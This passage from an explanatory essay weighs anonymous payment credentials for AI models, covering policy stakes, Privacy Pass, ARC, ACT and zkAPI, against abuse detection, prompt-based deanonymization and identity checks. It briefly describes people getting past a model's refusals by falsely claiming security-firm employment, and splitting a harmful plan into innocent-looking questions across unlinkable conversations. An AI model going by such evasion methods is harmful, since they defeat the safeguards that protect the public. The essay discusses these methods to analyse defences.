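The mathematics can detect overspending, but not a request for malware made with a valid ticket. For that, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, the policy stake. If the server flags a prompt as violating its rules, it calls the contract to destroy the stake, submitting the tag and, optionally, a reason or a hash of the evidence. The server can't keep the money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations.

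The server alone decides what counts as a violation. Because the contract records each destroyed stake publicly, outsiders can see how often a server punishes people, but they can't judge whether the punishments were justified without seeing the prompts. Crapis and Buterin describe no appeal process.

False alarms would make the stake expensive for honest users. Anthropic's latest classifiers would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If a server destroyed a user's stake at every such flag, someone who sent 2,000 innocent prompts would have a 63% chance of losing it, and a virologist's chance would be far higher. A $100 stake would also do little to deter a fraudster who expects to steal $50,000.

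Crapis and Buterin also don't explain how the contract would find the stake behind a particular tag in order to destroy it, since the tags are designed to stop anyone from connecting them to a deposit. The server could instead publish the tags of offending requests and require every later proof to show that none of the user's earlier tags is on that list. Offenders would lose access while staying anonymous, though the proofs would need more computation as a user's history grew.

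### Privacy Pass and its successors

Older anonymous tokens are already in wide use. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that Privacy Pass, an internet standard, uses blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it. In one version, the issuer signs a number m by raising it to a secret power d, and anyone can check the result with the matching public power e. All results are remainders after division by a public number n. To hide m, the user picks a random r and sends m·rᵉ. The issuer returns (m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r, and the user divides by r to get the signature mᵈ.

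With toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a user with m = 5 and r = 2 sends 7, gets back 28 and halves it to 14. The finished token is (5, 14). It passes the check because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't tell whose token it is.

A website accepts each token once, so an issuer that gives every user 100 tokens an hour limits each user to 100 requests an hour. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare has run the system since 2019 and now handles billions of tokens a day. The tokens let people use privacy relays such as Apple's Private Relay without identifying themselves to Cloudflare.

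Nobody can revoke a Privacy Pass token once the issuer has signed it, so a site that detects an attack can block the request but not the attacker's remaining tokens. Engineers have since drafted two successors, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT):

| Scheme | What limits use | What the server can do about an abusive user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | A fixed supply of single-use tokens | Refuse the request | In use since 2019 |
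| ARC | One credential that yields up to N tokens | Refuse the request | Draft standard in April 2026 |
| ACT | A hidden balance that the server reissues after each request | Reduce the balance to zero | Draft standard in April 2026, with a demonstration |
| Crapis and Buterin's credits | A deposit | Destroy the policy stake, if the contract can find it | Payment system live since October 2026 |

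ACT suits misuse rules best. The server has to return a fresh credential after every request, so it could answer a flagged prompt with an empty one, without needing a name or a deposit. But the user could then get another credential from the issuer, which may know the user's name but can't tell that this is the person who misbehaved. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft that uses ARC to admit automated visitors to websites, rules out deny lists and audits, and calls abuse controls that need the abuser's identity "incompatible with anonymous authentication".

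The Ethereum Foundation launched a working version of Crapis and Buterin's payment system, zkAPI, on 1 October 2026. In *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models*, Abrams (2026) explains that a payment server checks the proof and issues a temporary API key with a spending cap. The user sends prompts straight to the AI provider with that key, and the payment server later deducts the cost from the user's private balance. The provider can link prompts sent with the same key, so a user who wants unlinkable requests has to change keys often.

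### Harm that no counter measures

A limit on requests or spending works because software can count both. Anonymous credits don't help a classifier judge a prompt, although the provider can still screen each prompt. They also don't stop a provider from following a single conversation, since the user's software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one.

The provider can't link conversations, so it can't combine the evidence when someone splits a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions. Investigations like the one into the 2025 espionage campaign also depend on linking conversations. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had to manage 24,000 false accounts, and shared payment methods helped to expose one of the companies. With anonymous credits, each company could have made a few large deposits and, limited only by the price, sent millions of prompts that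 nobody could trace to a common payer.

### What the text gives away

A user's prompts can identify them even when their account is hidden. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how well a provider could match anonymous prompts with conversations it already held under users' names. They turned each conversation into an embedding and looked for the closest match among the named conversations.

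Among about 30 users of coding agents, the method correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for 50 to 75%, even though the researchers had removed file paths, links and usernames. Random guessing did so for at most 5%. Among 500 to 1,500 users of general chatbots, the method did so for up to about 10%, compared with at most 1% for random guessing.

The researchers set the threshold so that the method wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't in the provider's records. If a provider had equal numbers of known and unknown users, about half of its matches in general chat would be false, which is far too unreliable for banning anyone. For programmers, true matches would outnumber false ones by at least five to one.

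Rewriting the prompts did little to hide who wrote them. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that changes writing style and another that replaces names and removes quirks such as unusual capital letters. A user counted as identified if any one of their conversations revealed who they were, so a defence had to work on every conversation. The researchers could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, without knowing any names. A provider could use this to recover some of the links between sessions, but it might blame one user for another's prompts.

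Language models with web access can go further and find a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, stripped out names, links and handles, and asked an AI agent to identify the person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also worked from transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, and identified nine correctly, as far as the researchers could verify, and two wrongly.

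Lermen and colleagues warn that these forum users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide. Years of posts also reveal much more than one prompt. In Pham's collection of general chats, users typically wrote only 45 words in a whole conversation. Still, a short text can be enough to identify a well-known writer. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, jefftk (2026) relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's report that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise her writing from brief snippets.

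One participant in the Ethereum discussion accepted that anonymous payment would need to be combined with a network that mixes traffic and a small local model that cleans prompts before they leave the computer. The participant argued that even if a provider linked 80% of a user's requests by content and timing, the other 20% would stay anonymous. This would help someone with one embarrassing question if that question was among the 20%.

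### When the provider needs a name

AI companies are moving towards requiring more identification from users of their most capable models. Pham and colleagues describe real-name registration as a common condition for full access, and professionals approved for the planned looser filters would presumably have to prove their identity too.

The case for checking identity there is that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. In 2025 the spies got past Claude's refusals partly by claiming to work for security firms, a claim that an identity check would test. Suppose a check turns away 19 of every 20 would-be abusers and hardly any real professionals. If one applicant in 100,000 is planning serious harm, only about one in 2 million of those approved will be, and the provider can justify answering many more difficult questions. These numbers are invented, and nobody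 has published the real ones. Knowing a user's name also makes a ban harder to escape and gives investigators a lead.

Verification burdens people who can't easily produce credentials, such as independent researchers and students. The provider also has a list of who works on dangerous pathogens, along with their prompts, which would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A verified customer can also share access, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did with dozens of scientists.

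Anonymous credentials could reduce how much privacy users lose, because they let a user prove an attribute without giving a name. A university's biosafety office could certify that someone is a trained virologist, and the AI company would learn only that. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for age checks, in which the verification company can charge for each check but can't tell which website requested it. For virology, though, the group of certificate holders would be small. If there were 40 of them, their prompts would probably identify many of them. If one of them misused the model, the company could refuse the request but might not be able to tell which of the 40 had sent it.

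Anonymous access is easier to justify for weaker models. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run an open-weight model privately, without classifiers or logs, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading commercial ones. A provider that sold anonymous credits for a model of similar ability would give abusers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and it could still screen every prompt.
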